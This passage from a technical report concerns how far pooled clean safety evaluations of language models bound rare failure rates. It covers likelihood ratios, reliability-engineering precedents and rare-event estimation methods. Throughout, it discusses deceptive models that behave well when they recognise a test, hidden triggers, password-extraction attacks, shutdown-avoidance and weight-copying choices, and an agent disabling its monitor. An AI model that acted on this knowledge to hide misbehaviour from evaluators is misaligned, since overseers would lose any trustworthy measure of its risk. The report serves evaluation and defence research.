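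In the worked example, suppose that faulty graders account for 10 points of the 30 percent chance of shared blindness, and missing triggers or evaluation awareness account for the other 20. A control that proved the graders work would remove the 10 points, leaving a chance of 20 in 90, or 22 percent. The probability that a model with a clean record is dangerous would then settle at 2.4 percent instead of 3.2 percent.

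## How far should a pool without failures change anyone's beliefs?

An evaluator's estimate of the probability that a model with a clean record is dangerous depends partly on their estimate before the tests. Evaluators who start at 1 percent and 50 percent will reach different estimates after the same 10,000 clean trials. Statisticians separate the effect of the tests from that of the starting estimate by using the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the result if the model is dangerous divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. Multiplying the prior odds of danger by this ratio gives the odds after the tests.

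Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model fails once in 1,000 trials, which would be unacceptable, or once in 2,000, which would be tolerable. The probability of seeing no failures in 250 trials is 77.9 percent at the higher rate and 88.2 percent at the lower one, so the likelihood ratio is 0.88. An evaluator who thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher one from 50 to 47 percent. Forty such evaluations without failures, if independent, give a combined ratio of about 1/149, which would lower that probability from 50 to 0.7 percent.

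The same forty evaluations lower the probability from 50 percent to only 38 percent if both rates are ten times lower, and to 49 percent if the rates are a hundred times lower.

### The rate below which benchmarks are uninformative

Kaur uses this ratio to argue against the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless, and also against relying on them for very rare harms. Let p be the unacceptable rate and rp the acceptable one, where r is between 0 and 1. After n clean trials the likelihood ratio is [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^n. If an evaluator wants it to be no higher than some threshold τ, the number of clean trials must be at least

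n = ln τ / ln[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)] ≈ −ln τ / (p(1 − r))

Kaur's *evidential ceiling* is the most that one result can shift the odds within a fixed testing budget. For a shift toward safety, the best possible result is a clean run that uses the whole budget of N trials. Rearranging the formula gives the lowest rate at which such a run would be good enough:

p_min ≈ −ln τ / (N(1 − r))

Kaur proves two theorems, which together show that the budget allows enough clean trials to meet the threshold if the unacceptable failure rate is above p_min, but not if it is below, however varied the prompts are. p_min is about 1.4 in 100,000 when the budget is 100,000 trials, the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one, and the threshold only requires the odds of danger to halve. The failure rate depends on the scoring rule, so using a judge that catches more failures can raise a behavior's rate above p_min.

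Kaur's table of required sample sizes also sets the acceptable rate at half the unacceptable one:

| Effect of a clean result | Unacceptable rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of danger halve | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A dangerous model would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds of danger fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
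| Odds of danger fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Of the eight test suites that Kaur examined, seven have the 299 items needed to meet the 5 percent standard at a rate of one in 100. None has the 2,995 needed at one in 1,000, since the largest has 2,100. The forty pooled evaluations would be enough for every entry in the one-in-1,000 column but for none in the columns to its right.

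In Kaur's derivation, the threshold τ equals 1/(L × O), where O is the prior odds of danger and L is how many times as bad it is to release a dangerous model as to delay a release unnecessarily. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers a dangerous release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs a ratio of 0.01, the last row of the table. If the regulator starts from a 10 percent chance of danger, the ratio can be as high as 0.09. At a rate of one in 1,000, this reduces the requirement from 9,204 clean trials to 4,813.

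### A clean result compared with one failure

With one failure in n trials, the likelihood ratio is (1/r) × [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^(n − 1). Kaur finds that this result and a clean one shift the odds equally far when p is about ln(1/r)/(2n(1 − r)). For 520 trials, the size of the AdvBench prompt set, that is 1.3 in 1,000. Kaur describes the clean result as the stronger evidence above that rate and the weaker below it.

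| Unacceptable rate | Odds of danger after 520 clean trials | Odds of danger after one failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Divided by 13.7 | Divided by 6.8 |
| 1 in 200 | Divided by 3.7 | Divided by 1.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Divided by 1.3 | Multiplied by 1.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Divided by 1.03 | Multiplied by 1.9 |

In the top two rows, the failure is itself evidence of safety, so these rows don't show that a clean benchmark can cancel out a failure found elsewhere. At a rate of one in 100, we would expect about five failures in 520 trials, and at the acceptable rate between two and three, so a single failure fits the acceptable rate better. The failure and the clean benchmark support opposite conclusions only when the unacceptable rate is below about 2.7 in 1,000. In every row, though, finding one failure instead of none roughly doubles the odds that the model is dangerous.

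### Testing Kaur's assumptions

Kaur's theorems assume that the trials are approximately independent. With an intra-cluster correlation of 0.1, the forty clean evaluations are equivalent to about 1,230 independent trials, and their likelihood ratio for a failure rate of one in 1,000 against one in 2,000 weakens from 1/149 to about 1/1.9. A blind spot shared by every test has an even larger effect. If there is a 30 percent chance that every test would miss the behavior, no number of trials can cut the odds of danger by more than a factor of 3.3. Kaur similarly argues that if a model adopts one strategy whenever it recognizes a test, combining tests can't yield more information than that strategy allows.

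The number of clean trials needed to shift the odds also depends on which two rates are compared. Kaur sets r at one half because safety reports most often claim a 50 percent reduction in harm, which suits comparing an old model with a new one. An evaluator worried about a catastrophe would more naturally compare an unacceptable rate with one close to zero. If the unacceptable rate is one in 1,000, this reduces the number of clean trials needed for a tenfold shift in the odds from 4,602 to 2,302. If the acceptable rate is 90 percent of the unacceptable one, the same shift takes about 23,000.

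Comparing only two rates can mislead when the pool is large. The ratio of 1/149 strongly favors a rate of one in 2,000 over the alternative, but a model with that rate would pass all 10,000 trials only 0.7 percent of the time. Both rates fit the data badly. A rate of one in 100,000 fits far better, since a model with that rate would pass every trial 90 percent of the time.

The budget of 100,000 trials is also an assumption. OpenAI's audit covered 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, and a budget of that size would put the boundary at about 2 in a million.

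Pooling only increases the number of trials, n. The likelihood ratios of independent evaluations multiply, so a pool contains as much evidence as its members combined. If ten laboratories can each run 100,000 independent trials, their joint boundary is a tenth of any one laboratory's.

Evaluators can learn more from each trial by choosing tests that separate dangerous models from acceptable ones. Suppose that Kaur's invented expert campaign succeeds nine times in ten against a dangerous model but only one time in ten against an acceptable one. A single failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. The same reduction would take about 4,400 clean prompts if dangerous models misbehave on one prompt in 1,000 and acceptable models on one in 2,000. However, a high success rate against dangerous models is not enough to make a test informative. If the campaign also succeeds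 85 percent of the time against acceptable models, five failed campaigns divide the odds by only 7.6.

### How the prior changes the bound

An evaluator who wants to consider every possible rate needs a prior distribution over all of them. The flat or *uniform prior* and the *Jeffreys prior*, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100 percent, are two common choices meant to express ignorance. The table shows what these and some other priors imply after 10,000 independent clean trials. The last column gives the chance that the next 10,000 trials will also be clean.

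| Prior | 95% upper bound | Chance of another 10,000 clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.030% | 50% |
| Jeffreys | 0.019% | 71% |
| Average rate of 1 in 1,000 | 0.027% | 52% |
| The same, with a 10% chance that the rate is zero | 0.020% | 79% |
| The same, with a 50% chance that the rate is zero | 0.0046% | 96% |
| Uniform, with a 10% chance that the rate is zero | 0% | Over 99.9% |
| Average rate of 1 in a million | 0.0003% | 99% |

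(The priors with a stated average are the ones that an evaluator with a uniform prior would hold after enough clean trials to bring the average down to that rate.)

The uniform prior gives almost exactly the classical bound. The Jeffreys bound is about a third lower, at 0.019 percent, although a model with that failure rate would pass all 10,000 trials 15 percent of the time. Neither prior is neutral, because with no failures the bound depends heavily on how much weight the prior puts on rates near zero.

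The evaluator who starts with an average rate of one in a million learns almost nothing from 10,000 clean trials. The trials lower the upper bound, which was already 0.0003 percent, by only 1 percent of its value. This bound is about a hundred times lower than that of an evaluator with a uniform prior, and nearly all of the difference comes from their different priors.

The priors with a lump of probability at zero allow for a model that never shows the behavior. After 10,000 clean trials, adding a 10 percent lump to a uniform prior lowers the 95 percent bound to exactly zero, and a lump of just 0.2 percent would do the same. The uniform part has an average failure rate of 50 percent, so it gives 10,000 clean trials a probability of only one in 10,001, and almost any other explanation fits them better. If the rest of the prior instead has an average rate of one in 1,000, a 10 percent lump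 lowers the bound only from 0.027 to 0.020 percent.

Whether a lump is justified depends on the system. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use one for a nuclear protection system simple enough that it may contain no faults. They don't use one for self-driving cars, because they think software that relies on machine learning for such a complex task can't be expected to be fault-free. A lump would be at least as hard to defend for a language model, which chooses its words partly at random.

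### The debate over ultra-reliable software

Engineers argued about very low failure rates long before anyone tested language models. For civil aircraft, regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. For a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, that target allows about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered the target reasonable but objected that nobody could show that complex software met it.

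The result in the first row of the table was derived for software that has run for some time without failing. With a uniform prior, the chance that it will run for the same time again without failing is one half. For separate trials, the chance that m more will be clean after n clean ones is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 10,000 clean trials, the chance that the next million uses will all be clean is therefore only about 1 percent. An assessor with this prior would need to see a billion hours without a failure before giving even a 50 percent chance to another billion hours of safe operation.

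A stronger prior gets around this, but then the conclusion depends mostly on the prior. Littlewood and Strigini consider an assessor who tests software for 1,000 hours without failure and wants to conclude that it has a 50 percent chance of running for a million hours. In their example, the assessor must have given it a 46 percent chance before the test.

A good record with earlier products helps only a little. If a development method has succeeded in all n previous uses and the assessor starts with a uniform prior, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 92 percent after ten successes. Combining this record with clean tests of the new product raises confidence further, but Littlewood and Strigini did not expect a dramatic improvement.

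In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper also from 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated how long such tests would take. If the chance of failure in a ten-hour mission is one in a billion, one copy would run for about 10 billion hours on average, or more than a million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce a failure.

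Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the fall in a program's failure rate as programmers remove its bugs. In one experiment, a program's failure rate per input was 98 percent after programmers removed one bug and 0.08 percent after they removed six. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and just finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

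In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. The American death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

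Derek Jones, a software engineering researcher, objected to the size of that fleet in a 2025 mailing-list discussion. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass operation, while Jones was describing how to judge cars already in it. Both arguments are right for the question they address. AI developers can also collect far more trials after release than before it, as OpenAI did with its 700,000 conversations, but by then the public is exposed to any failures.

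### Conservative Bayesian inference

When the prior matters this much, an assessor should not have to invent a complete one. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, which Salako and Zhao credit to a 2011 paper by Bishop and colleagues, the assessor states only the beliefs the evidence can support. The analyst then considers every prior consistent with those beliefs and reports the result from the least favorable one.

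Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, work this out for an assessor who has confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some engineering goal ε. The assessor wants to know how confident to be, after n clean trials, that the rate is below a less demanding bound b. To make the clean trials as unconvincing as possible, the analyst puts all of the favorable probability at ε, the highest rate it allows, and all of the rest just above b, where a bad system has its best chance of passing. The guaranteed confidence is then

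θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

Suppose the goal is a rate of one in 100,000 and 10,000 trials are clean. Setting the confidence to 95 percent and solving for b gives these bounds:

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Guaranteed 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.052% |
| 50% | 0.030% |
| 90% | 0.0085% |

An assessor with 90 percent confidence gets a bound less than a third of the classical one. But more clean trials can never bring the bound below the engineering goal of 0.001 percent, because the assessor has not specified how the probability is distributed below that goal.

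In the self-driving example, Zhao and colleagues assume the goal is a death rate one hundredth that of human drivers. An assessor who is 90 percent confident beforehand that the cars meet this goal needs 69 million miles without a death to claim that they match human drivers, a quarter of the RAND figure. An assessor who is 10 percent confident needs 476 million. The assessor still has to justify the 90 percent, for instance by showing that a simple, thoroughly checked safety system can stop the car if the main software fails.

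If the assessor allows for a failure rate of exactly zero, a single failure removes all guaranteed confidence in any bound, because the analyst can place the whole 90 percent on zero, which the failure rules out. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by assuming that no car can have fewer than one death per million billion miles. Their assessor still needs 3.88 billion miles to claim a rate of 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, compared with 1.15 billion for someone with a uniform prior.

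The least favorable prior also depends on the question. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a formula for the lowest chance that a system will keep working after a series without failures. For the assessor in the middle row of the table above, who has 50 percent prior confidence, the formula gives at least a 75 percent chance that the next 10,000 trials will have no failures. Reusing the prior that was least favorable for the upper bound would give 86 percent, which is too optimistic.

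Incomplete records can mislead a cautious assessor in a similar way. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines records that show when a car's safety monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. Assessors who tried to use such records conservatively could still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. A pool that counts failures without recording their type loses the same information.

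Salako and Zhao extended the method to assessors who doubt that the trials are independent, and found that more clean trials can eventually lower confidence. A system with a low but nonzero failure rate should fail sooner or later. If it never does, the assessor should suspect more strongly that the trials are all alike, perhaps because they are too easy or the tests miss failures. If the system might have no faults, confidence keeps rising, but only to a limit. An assessor who starts with 70 percent confidence that the system is faultless and a 10 percent suspicion that trials are positively correlated can never be guaranteed more than about 87.5 percent confidence.

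### Moderate rates and catastrophic ones

Clean tests are good evidence about moderate failure rates. By the rule of three, about 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that self-driving cars injure people no more often than human drivers, who had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock accept that tests on this scale are practical. Similarly, 3,000 independent clean trials are good evidence against a failure rate of one in 1,000, and a laboratory that has already run them should report that evidence.

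The skeptics' arithmetic is equally hard to dispute at catastrophic rates. If even one failure in a billion uses is too many, 10,000 trials without a failure barely change the odds. Kaur concludes that for such behaviors developers should stop enlarging benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

The line between these cases can move. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complain that readers had attributed a fixed numerical limit to them, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had meant that the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence assessors can feasibly gather. Faster computers had since made very long simulated tests practical. But they argue that as the number of trials stops being the constraint, doubts about the test itself matter more, such as whether the software that judges the answers can be trusted.

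Another response is to avoid needing such low rates. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which engineers could never assume a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. About 30,000 clean trials can support a claim of that rate, and engineers have to add separate protection to make the plant safe enough. But they can't simply multiply the systems' failure rates to get the chance that all of them fail at once. In experiments, programs written by different teams for the same task failed together more often than they would have by chance, partly because some inputs were difficult for all of them.

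## Can other methods estimate rates too low for pooled counts?

With 100,000 trials, evaluators can learn little about failure rates below about one in 100,000, and OpenAI's deployment simulations can't resolve rates below about one in 200,000 messages. Pooling lowers these limits only in proportion to the number of trials. Researchers have tried to estimate lower rates by extrapolating from near misses, by making failures more common and correcting for the increase, and by calculating the chance of a failure from a network's weights. All of these methods rely on assumptions about unobserved cases in place of the missing trials.

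### What a yes-or-no count leaves out

Suppose two models are each tested once on 1,000 prompts. The first has at most a one in a billion chance of failing on any prompt, while the second has a 1 percent chance of failing on each of ten prompts. The second model will pass all 1,000 about 90 percent of the time, and its result will then look the same as the first model's.

Repeated sampling can distinguish models that have the same harmful-answer rate when each request is asked once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models. With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6 percent of requests harmfully. After 10,000 random answers per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of requests and Qwen to 64 percent.

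A prompt's *elicitation probability* is the chance that a random answer to it shows the behavior. Testers can calculate it without sampling if the behavior is producing one exact piece of text. A language model assigns a probability to each successive token (a word or part of a word), and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text, even if that is one in a trillion. A test of 1,000 prompts can then measure how the probability differs from prompt to prompt, even when no prompt produces a failure.

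### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used elicitation probabilities from a small test to forecast the worst prompt in a much larger set. Their method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate floods larger than any on record. It has four steps:

1. Find the elicitation probability p of each prompt in the test.
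2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, estimate S, the share of all prompts that score higher, and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to the score at which S is 1/n. This is the forecast for the worst of n prompts.

If p_n is the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds, the line implies

−ln p_n = C × n^(−c)

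where C and c = −1/a are constants. Each time n grows tenfold, −ln p_n shrinks by the same factor. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^−8, and one in 1,000 has one above 10^−4. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10^−2 for one prompt in 10,000, 10^−1 for one in 100,000, and 10^−0.5, or 32 percent, for one in a million.

To test the method on misuse, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They calculated the probability that two Claude models and their base versions would reply with a specific sentence of instructions, then used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, although 72 percent of forecasts were within a factor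 of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, and 72 percent of its forecasts were too low.

They also forecast misaligned choices, using multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying a model's weights elsewhere, with the system prompt as the random element. They predicted how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose the misaligned answer under the worst system prompt, and were off by 5 percentage points on average. When no system prompt in the test had pushed that probability above one half, the error was 14 points.

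Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work, and the uncertainty is large. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) notes that estimators of this kind use only a small number of extreme observations from the sample. With ten such observations, the standard error of c is at least about a third of c, even if the true relationship is a straight line. In the worked example, changing c by a third in either direction moves the forecast for one prompt in a million from 32 percent to 10 or 56 percent.

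Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) later tested the forecast in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They used real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

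They trace the method's errors to several causes. Chance variation in the top scores usually makes the forecast somewhat too high, and a curve in what should be a straight line can make it too high or too low. If deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that the test lacks, the forecast will be too low. To demonstrate this, they told a model to keep a password secret and attacked it with a set of prompts, 0.32 percent of which contained text optimized to break that model. A random test of 44 prompts has an 87 percent chance of containing none of these, and a line fitted only to ordinary prompts' scores gives no information about the optimized ones. A deployment of 891 prompts has a 94 percent chance of containing at least one.

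A hidden trigger is the extreme case, because the prompts without it may all have tiny elicitation probabilities.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models to make the forecast accurate. In the password experiment, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. But when they left out a rule that stopped training from raising the model's risk scores, the forecast improved while the highest leak probability rose from about 11 percent to over 50 percent. A developer who reports an accurate forecast therefore also needs to report how high the risk is.

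### Making failures more common

In importance sampling, testers draw from a modified distribution in which failures are common, then give each failure a smaller weight to compensate. If an answer x has probability p(x) under the original model and q(x) under the modified distribution, its weight is p(x)/q(x). The estimate is the total weight of the harmful answers divided by the number of all answers drawn. Suppose an unsafe version of a model gives 250 harmful answers in 500, each 5,000 times as likely as under the original. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 1/5,000, so the estimate for the original is (250 × 1/5,000)/500, or one in 10,000.

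Angell and colleagues made unsafe versions of the model by steering its internal activity toward harmful answers. To keep the weights on the samples from varying too much, they could mix the unsafe version with the original or switch back to the original partway through an answer. Their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

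The researchers checked these estimates against 10,000 ordinary answers per prompt but left out prompts where none of those answers was harmful, so the lowest estimates have no direct check. For example, they put the chance that Phi-4 would explain how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender at 5 in a trillion. For a request for ways to belittle someone, they estimated 1.5 in 1,000, about 300 million times higher. If both figures are even roughly right, an estimate for one prompt is of very little use for predicting the rate for another.

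Angell and colleagues used extreme value theory to cover unseen prompts. They took 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests and used the estimates for a random 30 percent of the rewordings to predict the worst cases in the other 70 percent. The predictions were accurate, but the test was mild because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first and almost every request had rewordings in both.

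Importance sampling is unreliable if the unsafe version does not fail in the same ways as the original. The estimate is still right on average, but a sample will usually miss any kind of failure that the unsafe version almost never produces. The estimate will then be too low, and nothing in the result will show it. Testers also need access to the model's weights to alter its internal activity. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during a test.

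Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, applied importance sampling to prompts instead of answers. They estimated how often a model would choose a particular next token on prompts from eight distributions, each of which draws every token independently. The true probabilities, measured with 4.3 billion random prompts per distribution, ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times. Importance sampling clearly beat ordinary sampling, but the models had only one, two or four layers. Harmful behavior in a deployed model usually involves long answers to natural prompts, which this experiment did not cover.

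### Reaching a rare event in stages

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used it in a method called RARETRAP, described in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They estimated how often ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 give answers of at least 20,000 tokens. For the open models, they also estimated how often answers are almost entirely repetitive.

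For Sonnet, they began with 1,000 random prompts and kept the 100 with the longest answers, all at least 878 tokens. They made small random changes to these prompts, accepting only those whose answers were also at least 878 tokens, until they again had 1,000. They did this twice more, keeping the tenth of the prompts with the longest answers each time, with cutoffs of 1,719 and then 8,118 tokens. About a third of the final 1,000 prompts produced answers of at least 20,000 tokens, so the estimate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or 0.034 percent. The procedure used 3,700 prompts. The same number of random prompts would have produced about one answer that long.

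RARETRAP makes its random prompts by converting 200 random numbers into 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a second, smaller model. These prompts are unlike normal use, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73 percent of the initial prompts sent to Sonnet. The estimates also depend on the vocabulary. For Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B, the estimated rate of over-long answers was 54.5 percent with the model's own vocabulary and 0.93 percent with that of a small Qwen model. Eshra and colleagues say that their figures are for comparing models under controlled conditions, not for estimating rates in deployment.

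They compared four of their estimates with ordinary sampling and found good agreement, but they don't claim to be accurate for much rarer events. Their lowest estimate, also for Sonnet, was about 2 in 10,000, a rate that pooled counts can already estimate. In 16 of the 40 tests on open models, the behavior was so common that 200 ordinary prompts were enough.

Splitting needs a behavior that becomes more severe by degrees. Answer length works, for example, because keeping the prompts with the longest answers leads toward prompts with even longer answers. But if a secret phrase makes a model sabotage its task, prompts that almost contain the phrase may produce ordinary answers, leaving no basis for choosing which prompts to keep.

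### Estimating risk without finding a failure

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the chance of a catastrophe without finding any input that causes one. In its example, a detector flags only actions that are extreme in 20 respects at once. If the features behind each respect are active one time in 100, independently of the others, the chance of a flag is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40, which is too low to estimate with any feasible amount of sampling.

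Wu and Hilton give another example using the SHA-256 algorithm, which scrambles any input into a string of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen string, so importance sampling would estimate the probability of that string as zero, but treating the output as random gives 2^−256.

The center is especially interested in models that behave well whenever they suspect a test. Even a very good deceiver might make a mistake once in a trillion inputs. Testers would never see the mistake, but a sensitive enough estimate of its probability could distinguish the deceiver from a harmless model.

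One approach starts with a distribution of inputs, approximates the resulting distribution of activity in the first layer, uses that to approximate the second, and continues to the output. The center describes a basic flaw in this approach. Suppose the first layer calculates a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the second calculates the same function again and checks whether the answers match. The answers always match, but a method that doesn't track how the first was calculated will treat them as independent coin tosses and estimate a 50 percent chance of a match.

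Wu and Hilton tried a simpler method called Quadratic Logit Decomposition. They recorded a model's internal activity just before its output on a sample of prompts, split each record into two parts, and combined every first part with every second. The method assumes the two parts are independent, and it turns 65,000 samples into more than 4 billion synthetic ones. It beat ordinary sampling but not importance sampling.

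*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) showed that calculation can beat sampling in a simpler setting, small networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs. The method calculates approximate means, covariances and higher-order statistics of each layer's activity from the weights. With as much computation as 5,695 samples would need, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with an error of under 30 percent. For events this rare, sampling with the same computation does worse than guessing zero.

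Nobody has yet shown this for a trained language model. Training gives the weights a structure that the random-network approximations ignore, and Wu and colleagues expect a method for trained networks to need information about how training went. Even a perfect calculation would miss any trigger outside the input distribution that testers specify. The center's example is a deceptive model waiting for an input that testers do not know about or cannot construct.

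### Scoring an estimate of one in a billion

Comparing these methods requires a way to score their errors. Squared error is unsuitable because estimating one in a million when the truth is one in a billion gives a score of only about 10^−12, although the estimate is a thousand times too high. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which for a true probability q and an estimate e is

q/e − ln(q/e) − 1

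An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4. An estimate of zero scores infinity, and importance sampling often returns zero when its search finds no failure. Wu and Hilton avoided infinite scores by adjusting each method's estimates to fit the true probabilities, which testers would not have in practice.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a more general score, the integral of (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) from t = q to t = e. A small positive ε keeps the score finite when the estimate is zero. The value of α sets how heavily the score penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5, it penalizes an estimate ten times too low about as much as one ten times too high, and at higher values it penalizes underestimates more. The score is *proper*, meaning that forecasters do best on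 average by reporting what they believe.

Parulekar and Liu adapted splitting to work on a model's internal activity and compared it with Quadratic Logit Decomposition on Wu and Hilton's data. Which method did better depended on α. With α at 1.5, their method did better on two of the three models and tied on the third. With α at 2, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate. A developer worried about catastrophes may prefer a method that overestimates, but only if it does so reliably.

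The "true" probabilities in such comparisons are also uncertain. An event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts, so the estimated probability has a standard error of 48 percent. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not a certificate of safety. Their method can count patterns of internal activity that no real prompt would produce.

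### Pooling the estimates

Estimates above zero are more useful than forty counts of zero because analysts can average them on a logarithmic scale with ordinary random-effects methods and see how much they differ. With prompts from the same vocabulary, RARETRAP's estimates for over-long answers ranged from about 0.02 percent for Sonnet to 100 percent for Phi-4-reasoning. A set of zeros would hide that spread. The spread is also too wide for an average to describe many of the models.

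As with biased small studies, pooling estimates that share a bias narrows the interval around the wrong value. Suppose eleven forecasts are each too low by 1.5 orders of magnitude on average, with a standard error of one order of magnitude. Pooling them cuts the standard error to 0.3, so the 95 percent interval extends only 0.6 orders of magnitude above the pooled estimate and typically misses the true value. The forecasts for toxic prompts, which were too low for all eleven models, show that this concern is realistic.

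Each estimate would need a statement of its uncertainty before anyone could pool it. An extreme-value forecast would need an interval for the slope and a check of how the result changes with the number of top scores used. Importance sampling would need a standard error and the share of the total weight that comes from the few heaviest answers. Splitting would need the spread across independent runs. If the prompts in each stage of the Sonnet example were independent, the standard error would be about 17 percent of the estimate, but they descend from the same few survivors, so the real figure is higher. A calculation from a network's weights has no sampling error, so its developers would have to show how large its errors are on similar networks with known failure rates.

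| Method | What varies at random | Lowest rate reached in tests | Assumption about unobserved cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled count | Test situations | Upper bound of about 3/n | None within the tested distribution, if trials are independent |
| Extreme-value forecast | Prompts | Worst of 90,000 prompts | The highest scores continue in a straight line |
| Importance sampling of answers | Answers to one prompt | About 1 in 10,000 with a direct check | The unsafe version fails in the same ways |
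| Importance sampling of prompts | Prompts made of independent tokens | 1 in a billion, in tiny models | The search finds every important kind of bad prompt |
| Splitting (RARETRAP) | Artificial prompts | About 2 in 10,000 | Severity rises by degrees |
| Calculation from weights | Gaussian inputs to random networks | About 1 in 570,000 with under 30% error | The approximations in each layer hold |

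A pooled count requires weaker assumptions than the other methods, but its upper bound can't go below 3/n. The other methods can estimate lower rates, though they don't guarantee an upper bound. Like the count, they depend on a scoring rule that recognizes the failure and on inputs that resemble those in deployment.

A high estimate is useful even if its assumptions are doubtful, because testers can look for the failure it predicts. A low estimate is harder to use, since a hidden trigger would also produce one. Before relying on a low estimate, a developer could run a positive control by planting a trigger in a copy of the model and asking a separate team to estimate the copy's failure rate without telling them about the trigger. If the team's estimate is as low as the one for the original, the method can't rule out a trigger of that kind.

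## How should a pooled bound be calculated and reported?

Forty evaluations of 250 trials each, with no failures, give an upper bound of 0.03 percent on the failure rate, provided that every trial is independent, involves the same model and could have recorded a failure. Allowing for differences between evaluations, older model versions and tests that can't detect the behavior raises the bound to about 1.4 percent, about 45 times higher. Evaluators choose the size of each allowance, so their report should state those choices and show how much the bound depends on them.

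### Six steps from 0.03 to 1.4 percent

Suppose the behavior is an agent switching off the program that monitors it, without permission. The evaluators first define a trial as one complete agent run and decide whether a failed attempt counts as an event.

Next they list every evaluation that anyone ran for this behavior, including unpublished ones. Medical reviewers often skip this step. Of the 166 reviews of adverse events that Warren and colleagues examined, 129 used only published studies. If an evaluation's result is missing, the cautious assumption is that it recorded a failure. In this example the list is complete and none of the forty evaluations recorded a failure, so the bound starts at 0.030 percent.

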